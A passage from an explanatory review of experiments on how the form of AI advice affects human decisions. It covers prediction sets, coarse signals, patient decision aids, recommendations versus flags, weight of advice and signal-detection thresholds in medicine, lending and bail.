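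On ordinary images, the sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. On corrupted images, they had some advantage, especially when they were short, because they were more likely to include the correct label. For the hardest corrupted images, which had the largest sets, the model's top answer was right 10% of the time and its top ten included the correct label 20% of the time, while the sets included it 90% of the time. But those sets averaged about 91 labels, which is a lot to read for one image.

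This difference in length may explain why the two trials reached different conclusions. A list of two answers out of 20 narrows the search, but a list of 91 hardly does. The advantage on corrupted images is also less reliable than it looks, because the sets happened to include the correct answer nearly as often as on ordinary images, even though the guarantee no longer applied. Zhang and colleagues report that this rate was usually nearer 80% for other selections of corrupted images.

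People did not seem to notice the value of the prediction sets. When the researchers asked how much they would pay to keep their display for another round, the amounts were about the same for all three kinds of advice. Babbar and colleagues had earlier found that people trusted prediction sets more than single answers, but their study, with 15 people in each group, was too small to show whether people were also more accurate with sets.

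### Whether users may answer outside the set

In the trials by Cresswell and Zhang, people could reject every answer in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether that freedom helps. Their 2,751 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and truck. In a strict version, people had to choose from the set, while a lenient version also let them select "Other" and name any category. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8%.

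People did better under the strict version across the whole range of settings that gave good results. Those who could choose an answer outside the set sometimes got a case right when the set lacked the correct answer, but they more often got a case wrong even though the set included it. This only partly explains the difference, because some of those errors must have been wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version also allows.

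Average accuracy rose when the system took away some of people's judgment, which is awkward for anyone who wants people to judge for themselves. But under the strict version, nobody can correct a set that lacks the right answer. A person who recognises a bear but sees only "dog" and "cat" on the screen must give an answer they know is wrong. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites later work on this danger, called counterfactual harm, where a person fails with the system's help but would have succeeded alone.

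The participants were online workers, and the worst result of an error was a mislabelled photograph. In medicine, a rule against diagnosing anything outside the set would be hard to defend, even if it raised average accuracy. A milder rule might let doctors go outside the set if they gave a reason. This would discourage careless departures while still letting doctors act on information the model did not have.

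### The objection from decision theory

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has shown how a person ought to use a prediction set. Decision theory has a clear rule for someone who knows the probabilities, which is to choose the action with the least expected harm, weighting the harm of each possible outcome by its probability. A prediction set doesn't supply those probabilities.

Suppose a doctor thinks that missing an infection is four times as bad as prescribing an unnecessary drug. The doctor should then prescribe the drug whenever the probability of infection is above 0.2. With the cut-off of 0.15 from the earlier example, the set includes the infection both for a patient with a 0.28 probability of having it and for one with a 0.16 probability. The doctor should treat only the first patient, but the two sets can look identical. A deadly disease with a probability of 0.12 would not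 appear in the set, though most doctors would want to rule it out. Every omission counts equally toward the 10% error rate, however serious the disease.

People use a set of possible answers in different ways. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether the set included it, while others read the set before looking closely at the image. Hullman and colleagues add that someone might treat every answer in the set as equally likely, or choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Recent theoretical work shows that this last strategy is best for a very cautious person who knows only the set and its error rate. The set alone does not determine a best strategy for someone who wants the best average result.

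Their argument favours showing probabilities, as in the skin lesion study, but only if the probabilities are accurate. Image-recognition networks are often overconfident, and correcting this across many possible diagnoses takes a lot of data. Even accurate probabilities reflect only the information the model has. If it lacks the fact that a patient recently returned from the tropics, a doctor who knows this should depart from its probabilities, but neither a percentage nor a set of diagnoses shows by how much. Hullman and colleagues also concede that people may not use probabilities ideally, so sets could still work better in practice.

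*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the sets conformal prediction builds are not always the ones that make people most accurate. In one example, three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert often confuses the first answer with the others but never confuses the second with the third. If the set contains all three, the expert is right 49% of the time. If it leaves out the first, the expert is right whenever the correct answer is the second or third, which is 60% of the time.

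So the set that makes the doctor most accurate on average leaves out the most likely diagnosis. Few patients would accept a display that hides this diagnosis because it tends to confuse their doctor. De Toni and colleagues tested their method for choosing sets only in simulations, and it assumes that people must answer from the set. Their example is more useful as a warning that the display with the highest average accuracy may not be one an adviser can honestly offer.

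### A coarser signal for loan officers

The opposite approach is to give people less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past loan applications. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI advice, and in another they saw the AI's exact score. In the other three they learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

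The 50% threshold gave the best results. Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. Given a choice, more than half preferred a simple signal or no AI to the full score.

Less information can help people who give too little weight to advice. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, but the specialist dislikes something in the file. The 60% may seem too low to outweigh that doubt. If the AI shows only "above 50%", which covers everyone from 51% to 99%, the result sounds more encouraging and the specialist may approve the loan. For an applicant with a 95% chance, "above 50%" is less impressive than the exact figure, but the specialist would probably approve that loan anyway.

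The experiment suited this approach unusually well because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they could do no better than follow it. "Above 50%" is formally a description, but under the experiment's rules it amounted to a recommendation to approve. The study therefore shows how to get people to follow good advice, but it can't show whether they would still notice bad advice.

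The threshold also depended on the payment scheme, which gave specialists 10 cents for each correct decision, whether to approve or reject. If a lender loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, it should approve only applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A specialist can apply that rule with the exact score, but not when told only that the score is above 50%. Without the exact score, the specialist also can't tell an applicant at 51% from one at 97% when deciding which file to check again.

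## Deciding whether to recommend, and when

The coarse signal steered the loan officers towards the AI's answer. A designer who wants to inform people without steering them has to decide whether the adviser should give an answer. Medicine has long left the answer out, at least in material written for patients.

### Patient decision aids

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a drug that prevents strokes. A patient decision aid might show that 8 in 100 similar people have a stroke within ten years without the drug, and 5 in 100 with it. It might also show that 1 in 100 have a serious bleed without the drug, and 3 in 100 with it. (These figures are invented.) The aid leaves the patient to decide whether three fewer strokes per 100 people are worth two more serious bleeds.

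The IPDAS Collaboration, which sets international quality standards for patient decision aids, says the aids "do not advise people to choose one option over another" because the best choice depends on what the patient values. It calls a decision good when the care matches the patient's informed and considered values.

Neutrality is harder to achieve than that rule suggests. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, a review for the same standards, notes that the guidelines require balance but barely define it. An aid that shows the strokes in large type and the bleeds in a footnote could steer the patient without recommending anything.

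An unusually large body of evidence supports these aids. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who had usual care, and were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They also scored lower on two parts of decisional conflict, the discomfort of not knowing what to choose. Their scores were about 10 points lower out of 100 for feeling uninformed and about 8 points lower for being unclear about their own values.

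Patients with an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. If 40 in 100 did so with usual care, 70 in 100 would with an aid. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this result, which comes from 21 of the trials. Regret was about the same with or without an aid.

However, usual care meant general information, a guideline summary or nothing, so these trials don't compare an aid that recommends with one that doesn't. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* stresses that the aids supplement a consultation rather than replace it, so many of the patients presumably read a neutral aid and then heard what their doctor thought.

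Some aids also help patients work out what they want. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 meta-analysis, covers 43 explicit methods for doing this. Together they reduced the share of choices that clashed with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis, which did better than the other methods, has the patient give each feature a weight and uses a formula to add up each option's weighted scores. If avoiding a stroke matters twice as much to the patient as avoiding a bleed, three fewer strokes count for 6 and two more bleeds for 2, so the formula favors the drug. If the weights are reversed, the scores are 3 and 4, and the formula favors going without it. The result is close to a single recommendation, but it depends on the patient's priorities.

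### When the doctor has a preference

A recommendation can lead people away from what they would otherwise choose. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical choices in which the healthiest option was obvious. A doctor recommended that option, recommended against it or made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly influenced the volunteers' choices.

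Milder hints can also shift preferences. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions the doctor mentioned good experiences with one of them and added, "Patients such as you whom I see do very well". This selective report of past cases worked as a recommendation, moving the average preference from 5.3 to 4.7 on a scale from 0 (the doctor's favourite) to 10 (the other treatment).

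This shift was small, but viewers who heard the doctor's preference did not feel they had significantly less room to take part in the decision. So asking users whether an adviser left them free to choose is a poor way to find out whether it steered them.

Real patients may have even less influence. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 257 men with early prostate cancer. According to *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, a later experiment, the urologists' recommendations depended mainly on the man's age and tissue samples, not on his attitudes. The 2017 study was not a randomized comparison, and a man whose tumour looks aggressive may have good reason to drop an earlier preference. But if the urologist never asked about that preference,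 the recommendation could not take it into account.

### Patients who want an answer

Many patients want their doctor's opinion. *The impact of a physician's recommendation* cites evidence that people who get no recommendation can be less satisfied with their decision and less certain of it.

In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy*, the physicians Quill and Brody object to neutrality on principle. They argue that a doctor who offers only "options and odds" confuses independence with autonomy. A patient can choose without anyone's influence and still choose badly by their own standards because they lacked the doctor's experience. Quill and Brody prefer a model in which doctor and patient exchange ideas and openly negotiate their differences, and the patient still makes the choice.

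This argument is strong when a doctor asks what the patient cares about before recommending anything, and weaker when a doctor recommends surgery to every man of a certain age. Peter Ubel, who worked on the studies by Gurmankin and by Scherr, told MDedge, a medical news site, that recommendations are an essential part of the discussion but that doctors often don't make them well. An AI adviser's recommendation should also depend on the patient's priorities. If the adviser has the odds of a stroke but no information about how the patient feels about bleeding, it can report the odds, but it has no basis for saying "take the drug".

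### A recommendation or a flag

Professionals also respond to the wording of advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to handle calls to an imaginary crisis hotline. Participants read eight summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as Caucasian or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

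One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Some got an unbiased version, and the rest got one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Under the participants' instructions, both messages meant that they should call the police.

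People who worked without AI showed no significant bias. The table shows how the biased model changed this. An odds ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If people called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51% of African-American men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 1.54 | 1.12 |
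| Clinicians, Muslim men | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Other participants, African-American men | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Other participants, Muslim men | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios were statistically significant for the recommendation, and none were for the flag. Clinical training gave no clear protection. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam explains the difference between the recommendation and the flag by saying that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a description lets people interpret it for themselves. Adam adds that the wording can limit the harm from a biased model but may not eliminate it.

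A less favorable explanation is that people mostly ignored the flags. Among non-clinicians, flags had no detectable effect on decisions, even when the model was unbiased. If people ignore a flag, it can't bias their decisions or improve them. More encouragingly, clinicians were more likely to call the police when the unbiased model flagged a call (an odds ratio of 1.57), but not when the biased one did (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls.

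Clinicians clearly followed biased recommendations more than biased flags. But the margins of error on the ratios in the table are wide, and a rough calculation from them suggests that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. The difference for Muslim men is more convincing. Adam and colleagues concede that stating a man's race outright may have put participants on their guard, so people without AI advice might be less fair when they only hear a name or an accent.

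The experiment supports describing over prescribing when a model may be biased, but neither version of the advice showed past cases. A range of precedent would also be biased if past callers had sent the police to African-American men too often.

### Colleagues' doses against the AI's dose

One experiment did use past cases. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis.

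For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw a chart of the doses earlier doctors had given similar patients, which is a range of precedent. For the rest, they saw one dose recommended by a system called the AI Clinician, with or without a list of the features that had most influenced how it classified the patient.

| Display | Average difference from unaided fluid dose | Time per patient |
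|---|---|---|
| Medical data only | – | 83 seconds |
| Chart of earlier doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 83 seconds |
| AI dose | 90 ml an hour | 79 seconds |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml an hour | 83 seconds |

Only the differences with AI advice were statistically significant, and the results for vasopressors followed the same pattern. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. But they compared each display with the medical data alone and didn't compare the displays with each other. The gap between 70 and 90 ml is small compared with the variation between cases (a standard deviation of more than 80 ml for both), so it is weak evidence that a single dose influences doctors more than a range does.

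The chart and the AI also often pointed to different doses, so part of any difference in their effect may come from the content of the advice rather than its form. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so a larger shift could be an improvement or a mistake.

In the experiment, the chart did not slow doctors down, which suggests that a well-designed range need not take longer to use than a single figure. Advice of any kind made doctors' doses more alike when the suggested dose was below what unaided doctors gave, but more varied when it was above. This may be because some doctors follow advice to give more while others hold back.

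### The case for a single recommendation

Accuracy is the best argument for giving a single recommendation. People usually do better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone (Noti and Chen, 2022, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*). They could match the algorithm by copying every answer, but they sometimes overrule it, and on average that makes the result worse.

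A single recommendation can also lead to better thinking than a list. In the trial with 228 critical care physicians described earlier, physicians who saw a list of two or three options to consider picked one of those treatments 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected a choice of options to protect physicians from bad advice, but there was no significant difference between good lists and poor ones. Showing options to avoid put physicians off some good treatments.

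Physicians who saw one recommendation were more selective. When the recommendation was good, they were much less likely than unaided physicians to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan (21.3% versus 48.7%). When it was poor, they were somewhat more likely to choose such a treatment (38.8% versus 25.5%), which usually led to a better result than a treatment further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think a simple message left physicians more attention for the patient. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

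The trial seriously challenges the idea that more options mean more independent thought, because it shows that a short list can be worse than one answer. But the cases were unusually hard, and the advantage over physicians with no AI could still be due to chance. The list also didn't include how often earlier doctors had chosen each option, so the trial doesn't show that a well-labelled range of precedent would also be worse.

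A recommendation can also save time. In the experiments described earlier, people took much longer to explore evidence or compare similar skin lesions than to read an answer. Patient decision aids lengthen a consultation by about a minute and a half when doctor and patient use them together, according to Stacey and colleagues. A doctor who did this with 20 patients a day would need an extra half hour. Aids that patients read beforehand have no clear effect on the length of the consultation.

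The least skilled people may gain the most from a recommendation, as they did from the network's probabilities in the skin-lesion study. But people who can't interpret the evidence can't easily tell when a recommendation is wrong, so they depend most on the adviser's quality.

### What it costs to withhold the answer

The value of a recommendation depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose people who see only the range of precedent make 82 correct decisions in 100, and people who see a recommendation copy it. Recommending then leads to 8 more correct decisions if the adviser is right 90 times in 100, but 12 fewer if it is right only 70 times.

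Most people copy some answers and overrule others, so a more realistic sum is:

**correct decisions = right answers accepted + wrong answers corrected**

Suppose people mistakenly overrule 5% of the right answers. With the better adviser, they accept 85.5 right answers, which beats 82 even if they never correct an error. With the weaker one, they accept 66.5, so to reach 82 they would have to correct 15.5 of its 30 errors, or just over half.

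As AI improves, withholding its recommendation leads to more avoidable mistakes. If the adviser improves to 98 right answers in 100, each hundred decisions made without its answer will contain up to 16 avoidable mistakes. A stronger AI might also choose better comparable cases and so raise the 82 that people get right without its answer, but they would still have to interpret those cases themselves. A hospital that preferred the range in 2021, when the available model was right 70% of the time, should not assume that choice is still justified.

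This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The better adviser makes 10 errors and people shown the range make 18, so the recommendation remains the better choice unless the adviser's errors are, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful. They might be, because one adviser used in 500 hospitals can make the same mistake about the same kind of patient in all of them. Mistakes by different doctors tend to fall on different kinds of patient, and a colleague may catch some of them.

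It also applies only to questions with a right answer, and not to what a patient prefers or what sentence a burglar deserves.

Finally, the balance can differ between easy and hard cases. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases are ordinary and 20 are hard:

| | Ordinary cases right (of 80) | Hard cases right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the adviser | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| Using the range alone | 67 | 15 | 82 |
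| Copying in ordinary cases, range alone in hard ones | 77 | 15 | 92 |

The mixed design works best, but only if the adviser can tell which cases are hard. Whether the adviser should recommend therefore depends partly on the case.

### After a first judgment

An adviser can ask for the user's own answer before showing anything. This keeps the record independent, and it also means the user forms a view before seeing the advice.

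Noti and Chen tested this design against several others. They recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that arrested people, if released before trial, would break the terms of their release. Each participant judged 50 real cases. In every group they made their own estimate first, and the groups differed in when an algorithm's estimate then appeared:

| When the advice appeared | Average score |
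|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When a second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate than the person's estimate | 0.825 |

The score is 1 minus the squared error. If someone predicts a 30% chance that a person will break the terms, and the person does, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.51. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

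Advice after every first judgment clearly helped, but people moved only about a third of the way towards it on average. This limited the harm from bad advice but also the benefit from good advice. Noti and Chen also examined data from an earlier experiment with the same design. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, people made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

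First judgments also became less independent over time. The algorithm never predicted a 0% risk for anyone. Participants without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. Participants who saw the algorithm's figure in every case learned to imitate the algorithm, including this weakness, and almost stopped predicting 0%, even in the estimates they made before seeing its figure.

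Doctors who are asked for their own judgment first can still be open to advice. In the 2025 simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors before seeing an AI's suggestion, then changed their prescription in 46% of trials.

### Past cases before the summary

If an adviser shows both past cases and a conclusion, their order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products from a description, an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half saw it after. The researchers reversed the judgments in some summaries to contradict the reviews, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example.

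The summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and by about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. When the two disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

Part of the explanation may be that an accurate summary adds little once someone has read the reviews. That would favor putting the past cases first, because people then use the summary to check an opinion they have already formed. However, the experiment used reviews of dog leashes and cameras, and each set was entirely positive or entirely negative. A judge looking at eleven different prison terms has a harder job than a shopper reading four complaints, and may rely more on the conclusion that follows.

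### Only when it is likely to help

One design in the experiment by Noti and Chen used a second model to decide when to show the algorithm's advice. They trained it on 6,250 predictions from earlier participants to identify when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. The model compared each new participant's first estimate with the algorithm's and showed the advice in 37% of cases. It chose correctly whether to show the advice about 74% of the time.

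People who got this selective advice scored higher than those who always got advice and about the same as the algorithm. They also kept their own strengths and continued to rate some people at 0% risk. Randomly timed advice did worse than constant advice, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments, not merely from giving less advice.

The improvement came with more missed risks. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% for people who always got advice. They also wrongly labelled fewer of the defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, 23% compared with 38%. A court that cares most about missed risks might prefer the constant advice. Both designs also produced a larger gap between the errors for black and white defendants than no advice did, although race was not one of the algorithm's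 inputs.

People also give more weight to advice when it is rare. When they saw advice only in some cases, they moved roughly 80% of the way towards it, compared with about a third when they always saw it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they can't rule out other causes. The extra weight is useful if the adviser speaks up at the right moments, but dangerous otherwise, because people will be less likely to resist a bad recommendation.

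Giving no advice can also mislead. In the experiment, the first estimate became final when no advice appeared. In a hospital, a doctor might take the absence of advice as approval, when it could equally mean that the case was too unusual for the system to judge. The screen should show whether the system approved the decision or could not judge the case.

Selective advice would also irritate professionals less. The sepsis system tested by Sivaraman and colleagues matched the original clinicians' vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time, so most of its recommendations on these drugs would only have confirmed what doctors already planned. In the think-aloud study, clinicians disliked advice on routine decisions, such as giving fluids for low blood pressure, and were more open to it on matters of discretion, such as how much fluid to give. But the system was least reliable in some of the complex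 cases where doctors might want it most, so doctors can want advice when it is less likely to help.

### On request

A simpler design is to give a recommendation only when the user asks for one. This is appealing for questions of preference, because patients can choose between deciding from the odds alone and asking "What would you do?" If they want a recommendation, the adviser can ask about their priorities before it answers.

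On questions of fact, whether users ask for advice is a poor guide to whether they need it, because someone who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask. Noti and Chen report that people who always saw advice often failed to recognise when it was especially useful. Such people would probably also ask at the wrong times, though this is an inference, because the experiment did not include advice on request. Judges in Scotland could consult a sentencing database whenever they liked but eventually lost interest, which is a further warning against relying on users to ask.

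Sivaraman and colleagues suggest the reverse arrangement, with the recommendation on the first screen and the alternatives available on request. This would suit a doctor with two minutes to decide, but most users might never open the second screen. If the aim is for people to judge for themselves, it makes more sense to show the past cases first and give the recommendation only on request.

### Beside the range

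The remaining option is to show the recommendation and the range together, which few experiments have tested directly. In the damages study by Saks and colleagues, an average with an interval worked well, but the average described past awards and did not recommend one. Nagendran and colleagues asked their doctors how useful it would be to see the AI's dose and their colleagues' doses together. Neither group was enthusiastic, with trainees rating the idea 3.0 out of 5 on average and senior doctors 2.4. However, those doctors had never used such a display, and in the same experiment their ratings of the AI's explanations were not clearly related to whether the explanations influenced them.

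The best argument for giving both the range and a recommendation is that each can expose a problem with the other. Suppose the adviser recommends 24 months for the burglar. A judge who sees only that figure has no reason to question it, but a judge who also sees the eleven past terms can tell that it is longer than all but one of them. The judge can then ask why, and may find that the adviser has misread a conviction or that this burglar threatened someone with a knife. In the think-aloud study, a consensus among earlier clinicians made physicians doubt their own choices, and it could make them doubt a machine's too.

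The comparison can also make a good recommendation look wrong. If sentences for a crime have been too low for years, as in the *Dalgliesh* incest case, a sound recommendation will fall outside the range, and a cautious judge may reject it for that reason. An adviser that departs from past practice should give its reasons next to the recommended sentence, so the judge can assess them and not just the distance from the median.

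## Testing whether people still judge for themselves

A judge can copy an adviser's figure or reach it independently, so a test has to examine how the judge arrived at the sentence.

Four things would suggest that the judgment is still the judge's own. The judge weighs the evidence, so the sentence changes when an important fact does, such as whether the burglar carried a knife. The judge keeps a stable standard, so the way a screen presents a burglary does not make it seem more serious. The judge can give reasons about the burglary, not just the adviser's figure. And the judge can still sentence a new burglar sensibly without the adviser.

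Disagreeing with the adviser doesn't by itself show that people are judging for themselves. A judge who always gives two months less than the recommendation disagrees every time, but the adviser still determines every sentence.

### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often ask for it twice, before and after the advice, and calculate:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

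A judge who first chooses 20 months, sees "12 months" and settles on 16 has a weight of (16 − 20) ÷ (12 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. This measure follows one person through one decision, whereas the anchoring index described earlier compares groups.

The average weight of advice is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was good, and 32% even when the description suggested it was poor.

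A judge who gives advice little weight may still be judging poorly. If the judge's first answer and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best answer is halfway between them, so someone who moves only 30% of the way is giving the advice too little weight. Someone who moves most of the way may still be judging for themselves, because the advice may have reminded them of something important.

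The measure also fails in some cases. If the judge had already chosen 12 months, the formula divides by zero. If a judge at 13 months sees "12" and moves to 11, the weight is 2, although the sentence has barely changed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much the handling of such cases can affect the result. It left out small gaps, capped the weights at 0 and 1, and averaged them person by person, which gave 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers. A method that gives more influence to large gaps gave 0.65 and 0.55 for the same two advisers, reversing their order.

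A first answer may not be independent of the adviser, either. In the experiment by Noti and Chen, people who always saw an algorithm's estimates began to imitate the algorithm before seeing its next estimate. A judge who would once have chosen 20 months might enter 14 after seeing advice in earlier cases, then see a recommendation of 12 and stay at 14. The measured weight of advice would be 0, even though earlier advice had shortened the sentence by six months.

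### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Yes-or-no decisions need a different measure. Suppose an investigator reads 200 files, half of which involve fraud, and flags the suspicious ones. Flagging a fraudulent file is a hit, and flagging an honest file is a false alarm. Signal detection theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to separate the investigator's sensitivity from their evidence threshold. Sensitivity is how well the investigator can tell fraudulent files from honest ones. The evidence threshold is how much evidence the investigator requires before flagging a file.

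**sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes about 0.84 and 0.20 becomes about −0.84. A positive threshold means the investigator leans towards "no", and a negative one, towards "yes". The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among fraudulent files as among honest ones.

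Suppose the investigator then starts to use an adviser:

| | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Honest files flagged | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 158 of 200 |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Evidence threshold | 0 | −0.33 |

Accuracy and sensitivity have hardly changed, but the investigator now wrongly accuses ten more people. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the adviser had no effect.

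A lower threshold is sometimes better. With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest files, −0.33 would be the best threshold for someone who considers a missed fraud about 1.7 times as bad as a false accusation. But the investigator or the law should decide how to weigh those errors, and here the display lowered the threshold without anyone noticing.

Advice can also make people more cautious about flagging a problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support caught 7% fewer cancers but cleared 28% more healthy patients, and they spent 13 seconds on each examination instead of 21. Such shifts may happen because people drift towards the AI's balance between missed cases and false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that 21 dentists and dental students brought their judgments of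 X-rays closer to the AI's pattern of detection. They also became more confident, even in their wrong decisions.

People also have to judge whether they know enough to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about details in films. The researchers deliberately used a model that almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 points and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it. Stronger models often got most of these questions right, so the loss of accuracy reflects the choice of model. The drop in "I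 don't know" responses is more worrying, because people had good reason to doubt the AI's answers.

### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment is the most direct test of whether the form of advice changes the threshold. Each of the 290 participants was in one of five groups. The first group had no AI. The second saw only a recommendation, the third saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the fourth saw a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Everyone judged ten puzzles with feedback on their answers and then ten without feedback.

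Sensitivity, like accuracy, did not differ significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. Compared with having no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. It was 0.09 lower with evidence alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shift was largest with an explanation, although designers often hope explanations will make people more critical.

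The groups with a plain recommendation or an explanation also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while the groups with evidence alone or no AI did not. All groups became better at telling real themes from false ones, and the group with evidence alone improved most.

People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, although their "experts" were lay people who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

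The case for showing evidence alone is weaker than it appears. Benk and Miller compared each design with no AI but did not report a direct comparison between evidence alone and a plain recommendation. Those two designs differ by 0.10, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that this could be due to chance. The gap of 0.25 between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much more convincing. People shown evidence alone also took about two-thirds longer per decision than people given a plain recommendation.

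The experiment shows that a recommendation can change someone's standard, but it is also unclear whether the lower thresholds were worse. Benk and Miller put the baseline threshold at 1.16, which is so cautious that even people who saw recommendations were still reluctant to say yes. For a task where misses and false alarms are equally harmful and equally common, this shift would have moved them closer to the best threshold.

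The evidence displays contained clues about word puzzles, not past cases. A judge who sees eleven earlier prison terms might respond differently, especially because those terms are themselves anchors. Studies in this field often use lay participants. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices.

### Evidence for and against each option

Benk and Miller's design without a recommendation comes from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023). Miller imagines two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks most AI advisers resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence. He calls this approach evaluative AI.

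Such an adviser may first rule out unlikely options. In Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions, the screen highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding) and against it (the asymmetrical shape, itching and recent change of colour). Miller mentions that similar past cases could also serve as evidence. A judge who proposed 20 months for the burglar could then see which earlier burglaries support a term that long and which support a shorter one.

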